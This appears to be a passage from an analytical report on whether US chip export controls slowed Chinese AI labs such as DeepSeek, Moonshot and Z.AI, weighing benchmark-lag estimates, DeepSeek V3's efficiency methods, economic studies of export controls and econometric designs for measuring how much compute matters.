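A change in these delays can look like a change in the gap between labs. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models, and expected that releasing Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would have ended talk of catching up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index within 64 days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model also beat GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Holding back models can therefore explain only part of the narrowing on those two indexes.

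**Tuning to benchmarks** has the same effect if Chinese labs do more of it than American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

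Tuning is the obvious explanation, but CAISI's own results suggest another. The table compares a public software benchmark with one that CAISI keeps private.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's score drops by 30 points on the private test, but that of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini drops by 32. The private test seems to separate strong models from weaker ones better, whichever country they come from. DeepSeek could also choose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing how the models did. That makes CAISI's figure the better estimate of overall capability, even if DeepSeek did no special tuning.

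The choice of test can reverse the trend. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores and finds that the open-weight lag peaked near ten months in December 2024, then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. The effect of the October 2023 rule should have appeared in roughly this period, so a researcher looking for it would see Chinese labs catching up in one data set and falling behind in the other.

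Hacking tests give intermediate results. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3. Here are the main estimates for 2026:

| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | 2 | CAISI |
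| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, at release | 2.1 | Raschka |

**Inferring compute from benchmark scores** assumes part of the relationship being measured. Epoch AI did this in its study of training compute for 11 models whose developers had not disclosed the figure. Suppose a lab with unusually good methods uses 10 units of compute to train a model that performs like a typical 30-unit model. An estimate based on its score would be 30 units, which would hide the better methods and make compute look like a more reliable predictor of capability than it is. If the lab is Chinese and the advantage comes from distillation, the estimate would also make its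 compute shortage look 20 units smaller than it is.

Direct estimates are much better for Chinese models than for American ones. Epoch AI labels its figures for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "confident" and its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". It has no figures for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

Secrecy about hardware makes compute look less important, just as uncounted smuggled chips do. If a lab trains a model with 40 units of compute and discloses only 20, it looks twice as efficient as it is.

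### What a shortage affects before benchmark scores

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so its results measure how well the model performs on hardware that DeepSeek may not have in quantity. Running a benchmark takes few chips compared with serving millions of users, so a lab can score well on benchmarks and still serve its users badly.

A lab short of compute can also protect its service instead of its research, as Alibaba seems to have done. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand took up the "vast majority" of the company's compute and left little for research, according to eWeek. Z.AI capped new sign-ups, and DeepSeek's service has often slowed down or failed. A study that measured only service or only research could therefore miss some of these shortages.

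The number of experiments a lab runs is probably the outcome that compute affects most directly. If one experiment in 20 finds a useful improvement, a lab that drops from 100 experiments a month to 40 will find two improvements a month instead of five. Its next model may be hardly any worse, because the lab can still use what it found earlier, but later models will be. Labs don't publish how many experiments they run, so the best substitute is spending on research compute, though few labs disclose that.

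Service problems are easier to see, but they depend on demand as well as supply. A lab that expands its compute from 100 to 200 units will still start turning users away if a popular release raises demand from 80 to 250. Comparing the lab with American labs that had similar surges in demand would be more informative than counting outages.

Users can also get open-weight models from other companies, which can run them on their own chips. DeepSeek's outages therefore limit its revenue more than the use of its models. Asia Society estimates that Chinese models account for nearly 30 percent of global open-source AI use.

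Scarce compute might raise prices, but prices also depend on subsidies, competition and how efficiently a model runs. A lab short of compute can also keep its price below what users would pay and ration in some other way, such as capping sign-ups. The fairly low price of DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore doesn't rule out a shortage. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in capability and price, on questions that both got right. DeepSeek's model cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the benchmark.

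The time between releases can change even if every new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose American models improve steadily and a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, each two months behind the frontier on release day. The lab's lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If a shortage stretches the interval to a year, which is Moonshot's worst case, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Measuring the lag only on release days would miss this increase.

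The interval between newly trained base models is a better sign of a compute shortage than the number of releases, because a release may not involve a new base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three months after Kimi K3, but Franzen describes it as the same model with further training.

### Success or failure by different measures

Critics of the controls, such as Brookings, mostly point to the quality of Chinese models. After Kimi K3 did well on the Intelligence Index, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

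Asia Society accepts that Chinese labs have built competitive models with a fraction of the compute, but it calls the controls a success because the labs struggle to serve those models to the world. Its argument would be stronger with evidence that American labs with similar demand had fewer problems, or that Z.AI would have had enough chips without the controls. But the argument doesn't contradict the benchmarks, since a country can be a few months behind in building models and much further behind in running them.

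Neither measure closely matches the military concerns BIS gave as a reason for the October 2022 rule. Hacking ability is probably the closest of the outcomes above. The lag in hacking ability is narrowing in AISI's tests, from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2.

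## Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient: the DeepSeek case

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Brookings saw the controls at work here: a lab with plenty of computing power feels little pressure to save it, while DeepSeek's engineers could not simply fill more buildings with the best chips. The argument has three premises:

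1. The controls made compute scarce for DeepSeek.
2. That scarcity led DeepSeek to its efficient methods.
3. DeepSeek would not have used those methods otherwise.

Brookings also suggested that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. That claim requires a fourth premise, that the gain in efficiency outweighs the loss of compute. If the controls leave a lab with 40 percent of the compute it would have had, the new methods have to make each remaining unit more than 2.5 times as productive (1 / 0.4) for the lab to progress faster.

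### What the $5.6 million covered

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of these, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

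The figures are consistent with each other. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all the training text. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at 39 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large cluster.

DeepSeek pointed out that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. At OpenAI, Z.AI and MiniMax, final training runs account for 10 to 23 percent of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. Buying chips costs far more than renting them for two months. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had cost about $1 billion.

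### Was compute scarce for DeepSeek?

Zhao and colleagues give the most direct evidence that chip restrictions constrained DeepSeek. They designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over two thousand. Liang's complaint about chip bans also suggests this.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage was mild when DeepSeek developed V3. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. Amodei judged from DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips that it was not much more constrained than American labs. However, he runs one of those labs and has an interest in denying that the controls backfired. RAND notes that DeepSeek operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, bought before the controls, and suggests that this large supply of compute may have helped it become efficient.

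Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, along with Google and Meta, as owners of clusters with tens of thousands of chips or more. Alibaba and ByteDance faced the same export rules as DeepSeek, so the rules alone cannot explain why DeepSeek had fewer chips. The paper presents efficient design as a way for smaller teams to compete despite the "exorbitant costs" of such clusters, which is a motive a small lab would have in any country.

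### How the methods work

V3's largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. In V3, most layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as training V3.

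Compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it does not have to process the whole text again. V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, the total is 9 gigabytes instead of 66. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

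V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so if one number in a large table is far bigger than the rest, scaling the table to fit it can round many small numbers to zero. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale and regularly moved the running sums into more precise storage. In tests, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit version's.

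The communication scheme reduces the delay that comes from placing V3's experts on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. V3's cluster has eight chips in each server, with fast links inside a server and slower ones between servers. Sending data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek's DualPipe software nearly halves the time for a step by sending one batch's data while the chip calculates on another. The router also sends each token to experts in at most four servers, so a token crosses the slow links no more than four times. The fast links then carry it to the right chips within each server.

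### Which methods the slower links explain

Zhao and colleagues describe several design choices as responses to the H800's slower links, which affect only traffic inside a server. Most clearly, they avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single layer's arithmetic and constantly exchange results. They also gave each server eight fast network adapters to compensate.

But Nvidia's standard H100 servers also have eight such adapters, and the links between those servers are no faster. A lab with H100s would have had much the same reason to hide its transfers and to limit how many servers each token visits.

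| Method | Would save money on any chip | Answers the H800's slower links | Earlier DeepSeek work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes | No, it adds traffic | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024 |
| Compressed attention | Yes | No | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Yes | Partly, because it halves some of the traffic | Tests on versions of V2, 2024 |
| Hiding transfers behind calculation | Yes | Partly | Software for a cluster built in 2021 |
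| At most four servers per token | Yes, in large clusters | Only slightly | A similar limit in V2, 2024 |
| No tensor parallelism | Sometimes | Yes | |

Mixture of experts fits the scarcity argument poorly, because it is the biggest saving in the table and slower links were a reason to avoid it. Compressed attention is not specific to the H800 either. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which uses DeepSeek's H800 setup as a reference for running models on Huawei's chips, reports that compressed attention reduces stored attention data by up to 93.3 percent.

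A method that only works around the H800's slow links can at best make it as fast as an H100, so it cannot leave a lab better off than it would have been without the export rule. Only methods that would also improve efficiency on H100s could do that, and the H800's slow links don't explain those methods well. A general shortage of chips could still have encouraged them, so it also matters when they were developed.

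### DeepSeek's habits before the controls

Mixture of experts dates from 1991, and Google had used it in large language models before DeepSeek existed. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek's version, which uses more and smaller experts. Its 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the computation. The researchers ran their experiments on A100s or H800s, so the design did not depend on the newer H800.

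These dates cannot settle the question, because DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and has published only since the first rule. Better evidence comes from a cluster that its team built in 2021, when any Chinese company could buy Nvidia's best chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose a cheaper version of the A100 that fits into ordinary servers, and gave each server one network adapter where Nvidia's own design has nine. Each server had 83 percent of the speed of Nvidia's server at 60 percent of the price. With the simpler network included, the whole cluster cost half as much as one built to Nvidia's design.

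The team made up for the slower connections with a software library, HFReduce, which combines the AI chips' results on the servers' ordinary processors while the AI chips keep calculating. Training one image-recognition model took half as long with it as with the standard software. The engineers who later built V3 were therefore already accepting slower connections to save money, and compensating with software, about a year before the first chip rule. They would probably have looked for similar savings without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency.

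Alibaba's choices are also evidence against a simple link between compute scarcity and efficient training methods. Under the same export controls, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model that takes 394 billion operations per token to train. That is 1.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 takes, even though V3 has nine times as many parameters.

### Costs fall everywhere

AI gets cheaper in countries without chip restrictions too, so only efficiency beyond the general trend could be due to scarcity. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. They found that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14. RAND adds that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Together, these rates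 make a given capability four times cheaper after 12 months:

2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 4

Amodei guessed the same rate and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train about a year before V3. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two in compute, so an ordinary model at V3's level should have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. The next table assumes that Sonnet cost either $30 million or $50 million, which would make V3 5.4 or 9 times cheaper. The last two columns divide that saving by the expected saving, so a figure above 1 means that V3 cost less than the trend predicts.

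| Compute needed halves every | Expected saving | Actual / expected, if Sonnet cost $30 million | Actual / expected, if Sonnet cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.1 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 8 times | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 months | 15 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Even in the most favorable case, scarcity can explain an efficiency gain of less than a factor of two. The weakness of this estimate is that a competitor supplied both the price range and the judgment of V3's quality.

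Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 gives a very different result. Meta released Llama 3.1 five months before V3 and trained it on a similar amount of text, but used about ten times as much compute, and V3 outperformed it. Five months of ordinary progress explain a factor of only about 1.5. This fits the Brookings view that labs with plenty of chips waste them. But Anthropic could also buy any chip it could afford, and by Amodei's account it was about as efficient as the trend would predict. Efficiency evidently varies widely even among labs that face no export controls.

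R1 seems further ahead of the trend. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 used ten times as much training compute as R1, which came out only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. But Epoch AI also points out that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute. R1 therefore needed less training compute at least partly because DeepSeek was following OpenAI.

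In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance is falling 13-fold a year, much faster than earlier estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year. Both figures measure the price of using models, not the cost of training them, so they do not replace the 8-month figure in the table. They do provide a baseline for judging claims about cheap Chinese models. By Epoch AI's estimate, a model that matches last year's best at a thirteenth of the price has only kept pace with the overall trend.

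R1's price was remarkably low by that standard. RAND reports that DeepSeek charged 4 percent of what OpenAI charged for o1. Prices falling 13-fold a year would take about 15 months to drop that far. But a price also includes a profit margin. OpenAI had few competitors in reasoning models at first, and some analysts suspected that DeepSeek's margins were thin.

An annual rate is also a crude way to judge a single model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress comes mostly from a few large changes in architecture, and that the gains are much smaller for models trained with little compute. A lab that has just adopted a major change will look far ahead of the trend for a while, whatever its reasons for adopting it. The right rate may be even higher for followers, because they only have to match what someone else has already achieved. *Catch up algorithmic progress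 might actually be 60 per year* proposes that the compute needed to catch up falls 60-fold each year, although one response to it calls the figure an overestimate. If the rate were close to that, V3 would be far behind the trend.

### Pressure to save and room to experiment

RAND replies that American labs keep getting more efficient too, and that a shortage of compute limits the experiments that lead to such gains. It adds that if having less compute produced better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. That last point answers only the claim that scarcity helps on balance, because a lab with less compute can be more efficient than one with more and still build worse models.

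Developing V3's compute-saving methods itself took compute. Before using 8-bit arithmetic in V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The larger was similar to V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token to train. Training it once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers would take about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of the compute used to train V3. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, this comparison would cost up to $450,000. A lab with a tenth of DeepSeek's compute would have had to run a smaller test or use 8-bit arithmetic without testing it first.

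Epoch AI thinks scarcity could encourage efficiency, since a lab short of compute has more to gain from risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a lab with enormous training runs may prefer proven methods because a failure would waste more compute. On balance, though, Epoch AI thinks compute-rich labs probably find new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers about twice as much. It also points out that many of the most important advances, including the Transformer architecture and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

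Scarcity may still have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward ways of saving compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. This is better evidence for the second premise than DeepSeek's story because it covers a whole country's research. But it is only an association, and ChatGPT came out soon after the first rule, which gave researchers everywhere a reason to work on running large models efficiently, perhaps especially those with small budgets. A larger share of papers on efficiency also does not show that Chinese models became more efficient.

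### The labs that did not succeed

People discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded. Labs that shrank or stopped training large models under the same rules rarely appear in the debate, and leaving them out makes scarcity look more productive than it was.

Suppose ten labs would each have had 100 units of compute without export controls, but have 50 with them. Two labs find methods that make their chips 1.5 times as efficient, five carry on as before, and three give up. Someone who studies only the two successful labs finds that efficiency rose by 50 percent. But each of those two has 75 units of effective compute, less than the 100 it would have had without the controls. The ten labs together have 400 units (2 × 75 + 5 × 50) instead of 1,000, unless other labs take over the chips of the three that gave up.

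A fair count would follow every Chinese lab that was training large models before the October 2023 rule, including those that quit. It would also compare them with labs elsewhere, since some would have quit anyway for lack of money or customers. DeepSeek is the favorite example of what scarcity can do, but it is not representative of these labs. It had 10,000 A100s and a hedge fund behind it, so it probably had more compute than most Chinese start-ups and suffered less from scarcity than many other labs.

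The same selection affects methods, because papers mostly describe the ones that worked. Zhao and colleagues mention an exception, a compact number format they developed to reduce traffic between chips, which would have directly addressed the problem of slow links. It preserved accuracy well, but converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent to the transfer time, so they dropped it.

### What later models add

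Chinese labs faced tighter limits after V3, so if scarcity drives efficiency, their advantage should have grown. *DeepSeek V4* describes further savings in DeepSeek's 2026 model, including hybrid attention for long texts and a refined mixture of experts. These savings continue work that DeepSeek began with V2 and would be useful on any chip.

DeepSeek does not have a clear lead in cost. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on some benchmarks and more expensive on others, even though OpenAI has far more chips. But this comparison uses prices, and OpenAI may have distilled its small model from a larger one that cost much more to train.

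Z.AI's GLM-5.4, which the company says can match much larger models, is a more recent possible example of scarcity leading to efficiency. It came out four days after the rule on renting chips abroad took effect, much too soon for that rule to have prompted its design. The older limits could have, but a smaller model also costs less to run, which would appeal to Z.AI even without a chip shortage.

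## Study designs that identify part of the effect

Economists have found usable comparison groups for narrower questions than whether chip controls slow AI. They can estimate what happens to a Chinese company when it loses access to an American product or when the US government blacklists it. None of these estimates measures effects on AI models, but combined with a range of assumptions, they help to show how much researchers could learn about compute from the chip controls.

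### The products that escaped the 2007 rule

In July 2006 BIS disclosed a draft rule to restrict exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses in 77 customs categories. After public comments it dropped 18 categories, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of those 59 categories with firms that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped ones. The data cover about 10,400 firms between 2000 and 2013.

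Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patents related to them, an increase of only 0.07 patents per firm a year. This implies a rise from about one patent a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

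These results support the view that controls can provoke innovation, but BIS did not pick the 18 products at random. It looked first at military usefulness, then at how much American companies exported and whether China could buy the product elsewhere. Firms that used products with more military value might have increased their research even without the controls. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar one, patents still rose but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms' imports had also been rising slightly before 2007, perhaps because the firms had seen the draft and bought early.

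Research spending and patents also measure effort more than success. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent, and the researchers leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

### Companies on the Entity List

Entity List decisions single out companies, so unlisted Chinese companies can serve as the comparison. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms, those with enough financial data, with unlisted firms in the same industries from 2012 to 2024. It uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's method for treatments that start at different times. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent on average, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. Profits and solvency did not change significantly.

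The sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. That leaves out firms that closed quickly, which probably makes listing look less harmful than it was. It also leaves out Z.AI, which BIS listed in 2025. Listing could also look more harmful than it was, because a listed firm that moved its business to a new company would seem to have shrunk.

Economists disagree even about whether listing increases or reduces a firm's innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, studied 182 listed firms among about 28,000 Chinese firms that regularly filed patents. Listing reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents, and the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers in which listing increased innovation.

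### Trade in chips and chipmaking tools

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It follows 32 customs codes for semiconductor products through four rounds of US controls, and compares restricted products sold to China with unrestricted products sold to China and with the same restricted products sold elsewhere. Suppose American exports of restricted chips to China fall to 60 percent of their old level and exports of unrestricted products to China fall to 80 percent, while sales to other countries stay the same. The estimated effect is a fall of 25 percent (60 / 80 = 0.75), because a general decline in trade with China explains the rest.

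American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent in the preferred estimate, which was only weakly significant, and by 36 percent in another. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other six economies rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling, since the Netherlands and Japan were preparing their own limits.

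Bonnet and colleagues calculate that American chip exports fell as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. That seems far too small a fall for rules that nearly banned the best AI chips. The likely reason is that customs codes mix AI chips with ordinary ones. The researchers had to treat 11 of their 13 chip codes as restricted, even though the rules did not cover older kinds of chips. Nvidia also has its chips made mainly in Taiwan, so a sale to China may not appear in American export data.

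### Research on AI itself

Jin and colleagues, who found the shift in Chinese research toward saving compute, also studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that users make to work on themselves, in the five weeks before and the five weeks after each of four US policy announcements. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

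The study inferred a user's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, GitHub's usual standard, that window includes the whole European working day and a New York morning. One of the four announcements was the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking and is not an export control. A chip ban also takes months to reduce a lab's compute, so a jump within five weeks must be a reaction to the news.

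*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a paper presented in April 2026, comes closer to measuring the right outcome. It reports that AI benchmark performance rose after successive phases of the restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But scores were rising everywhere, so this does not show that the restrictions helped or that they did no harm.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) provide a better model for future work in their study of the China Initiative, a 2018 US program that made research with Chinese scientists harder. All Chinese researchers faced the same program, but it mattered most to those with American co-authors. Aghion and colleagues compared this group with researchers who had European co-authors and estimated that the program reduced citations to the affected researchers by 6 percent a year. The same approach could work for AI labs that faced the same rule but depended to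 different degrees on what it restricted.

### Why these results do not carry over to models

A company's finances are a poor guide to the quality of its models, and the two can move in opposite directions. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's V3, so a fall in revenue need not have slowed its development, and a phone maker could lose most of its revenue without its AI research getting worse. Patents are no better as a guide, because labs like DeepSeek publish their methods and release their models openly, and a lab could double its patents while falling further behind. Trade figures measure the dollar value of goods that cross a border, so they exclude rented chips and don't distinguish an H20 from an H200 sold at the same price.

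The treatments also differ. A manufacturer that loses one imported part can redesign its product, after which the loss may no longer matter, but a lab that loses compute has less of it for every later experiment and model. The average response of thousands of manufacturers is therefore a poor guide to how seven AI developers would respond.

### The controls as an instrumental variable

Dividing the controls' effect on capability by their effect on compute, as Angrist did with the draft lottery, treats the controls as an instrumental variable, which is something related to capability only through its effect on compute. This method requires the controls to be as good as random, and they are not. It also requires them to push every lab's compute in the same direction, but a lab that stockpiled chips before a deadline may have had more compute for a while because of them.

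The hardest condition is the exclusion restriction. It requires that the controls affect capability only through compute, so that a lab with a given amount of compute would do equally well with or without them. In symbols, where Z is 1 with the controls and 0 without them, D is the lab's compute and Y is the capability it would reach:

Y(Z = 1, D = d) = Y(Z = 0, D = d) for every d

Several plausible channels break it:

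| Channel | Effect on the lab's models | Compute then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing subsidizes research staff in response | Better | Less important |
| Outside programmers do more work on Chinese open models | Better | Less important |
| The lab loses American collaborators | Worse | More important |
| Engineers spend months rewriting software for Chinese chips | Worse | More important |
| Customers avoid a blacklisted company, leaving less money for research | Worse | More important |

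Cao and colleagues provide evidence for the loss of collaborators, though mostly outside AI. Albertson and colleagues offer the loss of customers as one of their explanations for the fall in revenue.

Some reactions to the controls are consistent with the exclusion restriction, which requires the controls to affect outcomes only through compute. If a lab adopts a training method that needs less compute because it has fewer chips, the controls still act through compute, and the estimate measures the effect of losing compute after the lab has adapted. Beijing's block on H200 imports also acts through compute, so it doesn't violate the restriction if the researcher counts the blocked chips as part of the lost compute.

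The error from a violated exclusion restriction grows as more compute gets past the ban. Suppose each unit of lost compute delays a lab by 0.1 months, and subsidies provoked by the controls save it two months. If the controls take away 80 units, the delay is 8 − 2 = 6 months, and dividing the delay by the lost compute gives 0.075 months per unit. If rental and smuggling reduce the loss to 40 units, the delay is 4 − 2 = 2 months, and the estimate falls to 0.05, half the true value. Even a perfect count of rented and smuggled chips would not fix this, because the measured delay would still include the effect of the subsidies.

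### Bounds instead of a single number

The economist Charles Manski developed a method for cases where no believable set of assumptions yields a single answer. The researcher starts with weak assumptions, reports every value consistent with them and the data, and then shows how each further assumption narrows the range.

In the invented example, Alibaba's best model scores 60 with the controls, on a test that runs from 0 to 100. Its score without them must also lie between 0 and 100, so the effect of the controls is between −40 and +60. If we assume that the controls did not help Alibaba, the range shrinks to between −40 and 0. If we also assume that without them Alibaba would have done no better than the American lab, which scored 70, the effect is between −10 and 0. Critics who think scarcity helps would reject the first assumption, which would make the range −10 to +60. Gregory Allen,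 who thinks China might have taken the lead, could reject the second, which would make it −40 to 0.

The same method can show how little the controls reveal about the value of compute. It needs a low and a high figure for the compute lost and for the delay:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss of compute | 30% | Assumed |
| High loss of compute | 71% | Calculated from a sourced projection |
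| Low delay caused by the controls | 1 month | Assumed |
| High delay caused by the controls | 7 months | Sourced lag; assumes the controls caused all of it |

The high loss comes from IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, which projects that selling China as many H200s as the January 2026 rule allows would raise its total processing power by over 250 percent. China would have at least 3.5 times as much with those chips, so without them it has about 71 percent less than it would have had (1 − 1 / 3.5). Using this as the high estimate assumes Chinese companies would have bought about that many chips without the controls. The seven-month figure is Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models.

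A 30 percent loss is 0.51 halvings of compute and a 71 percent loss is 1.81. Dividing the delays by these gives the months of delay per halving:

| | 1 month of delay | 7 months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of compute lost | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| 71% of compute lost | 0.6 | 3.9 |

The highest value is about 25 times the lowest. A forecaster using this range would estimate that a lab that lost three quarters of its compute would be set back by anywhere from about one month to more than two years. Knowing the loss of compute exactly would still leave a sevenfold range, while knowing the delay exactly would leave a 3.5-fold range. In this example, better evidence about the delay would therefore help more than a better count of chips.

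Even this range depends on assumptions that some people reject. The lower bound is zero if the controls might have caused no delay, and negative if they might have sped up Chinese labs. Other sources also imply a larger loss of compute. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that, without chip exports, the United States would have at least 21 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that to 1.2 times. The change is more than 17-fold, or over four halvings, but it covers only one year's new chips and may partly reflect chips that American buyers would lose.

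### A better test: the November 2026 rule

The rule on renting chips abroad gives researchers two advantages over the earlier rules. Chinese labs differ in how much they relied on these rentals, so researchers can compare them with each other instead of with American labs. The date when a lab loses compute is also clearer, because it loses rented chips as soon as the contract ends but keeps the chips it already owns under a sales ban.

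Comparing Chinese labs with one another removes the effect of anything that influences them all equally, including much of Beijing's policy. It also avoids the large financial gap between Chinese and US labs. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The comparison could take this form:

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β · (sᵢ × Postₜ) + eᵢₜ

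Y is the outcome for lab i at time t, such as the months between newly trained base models. The term aᵢ allows for lasting differences between labs, bₜ for changes common to all of them, and eᵢₜ for chance. The term sᵢ is the share of its compute that lab i rented abroad before the rule, and Post is 1 after the rule takes effect. β is the extra change in Y for a lab that rented all its compute abroad, compared with a lab that rented none abroad.

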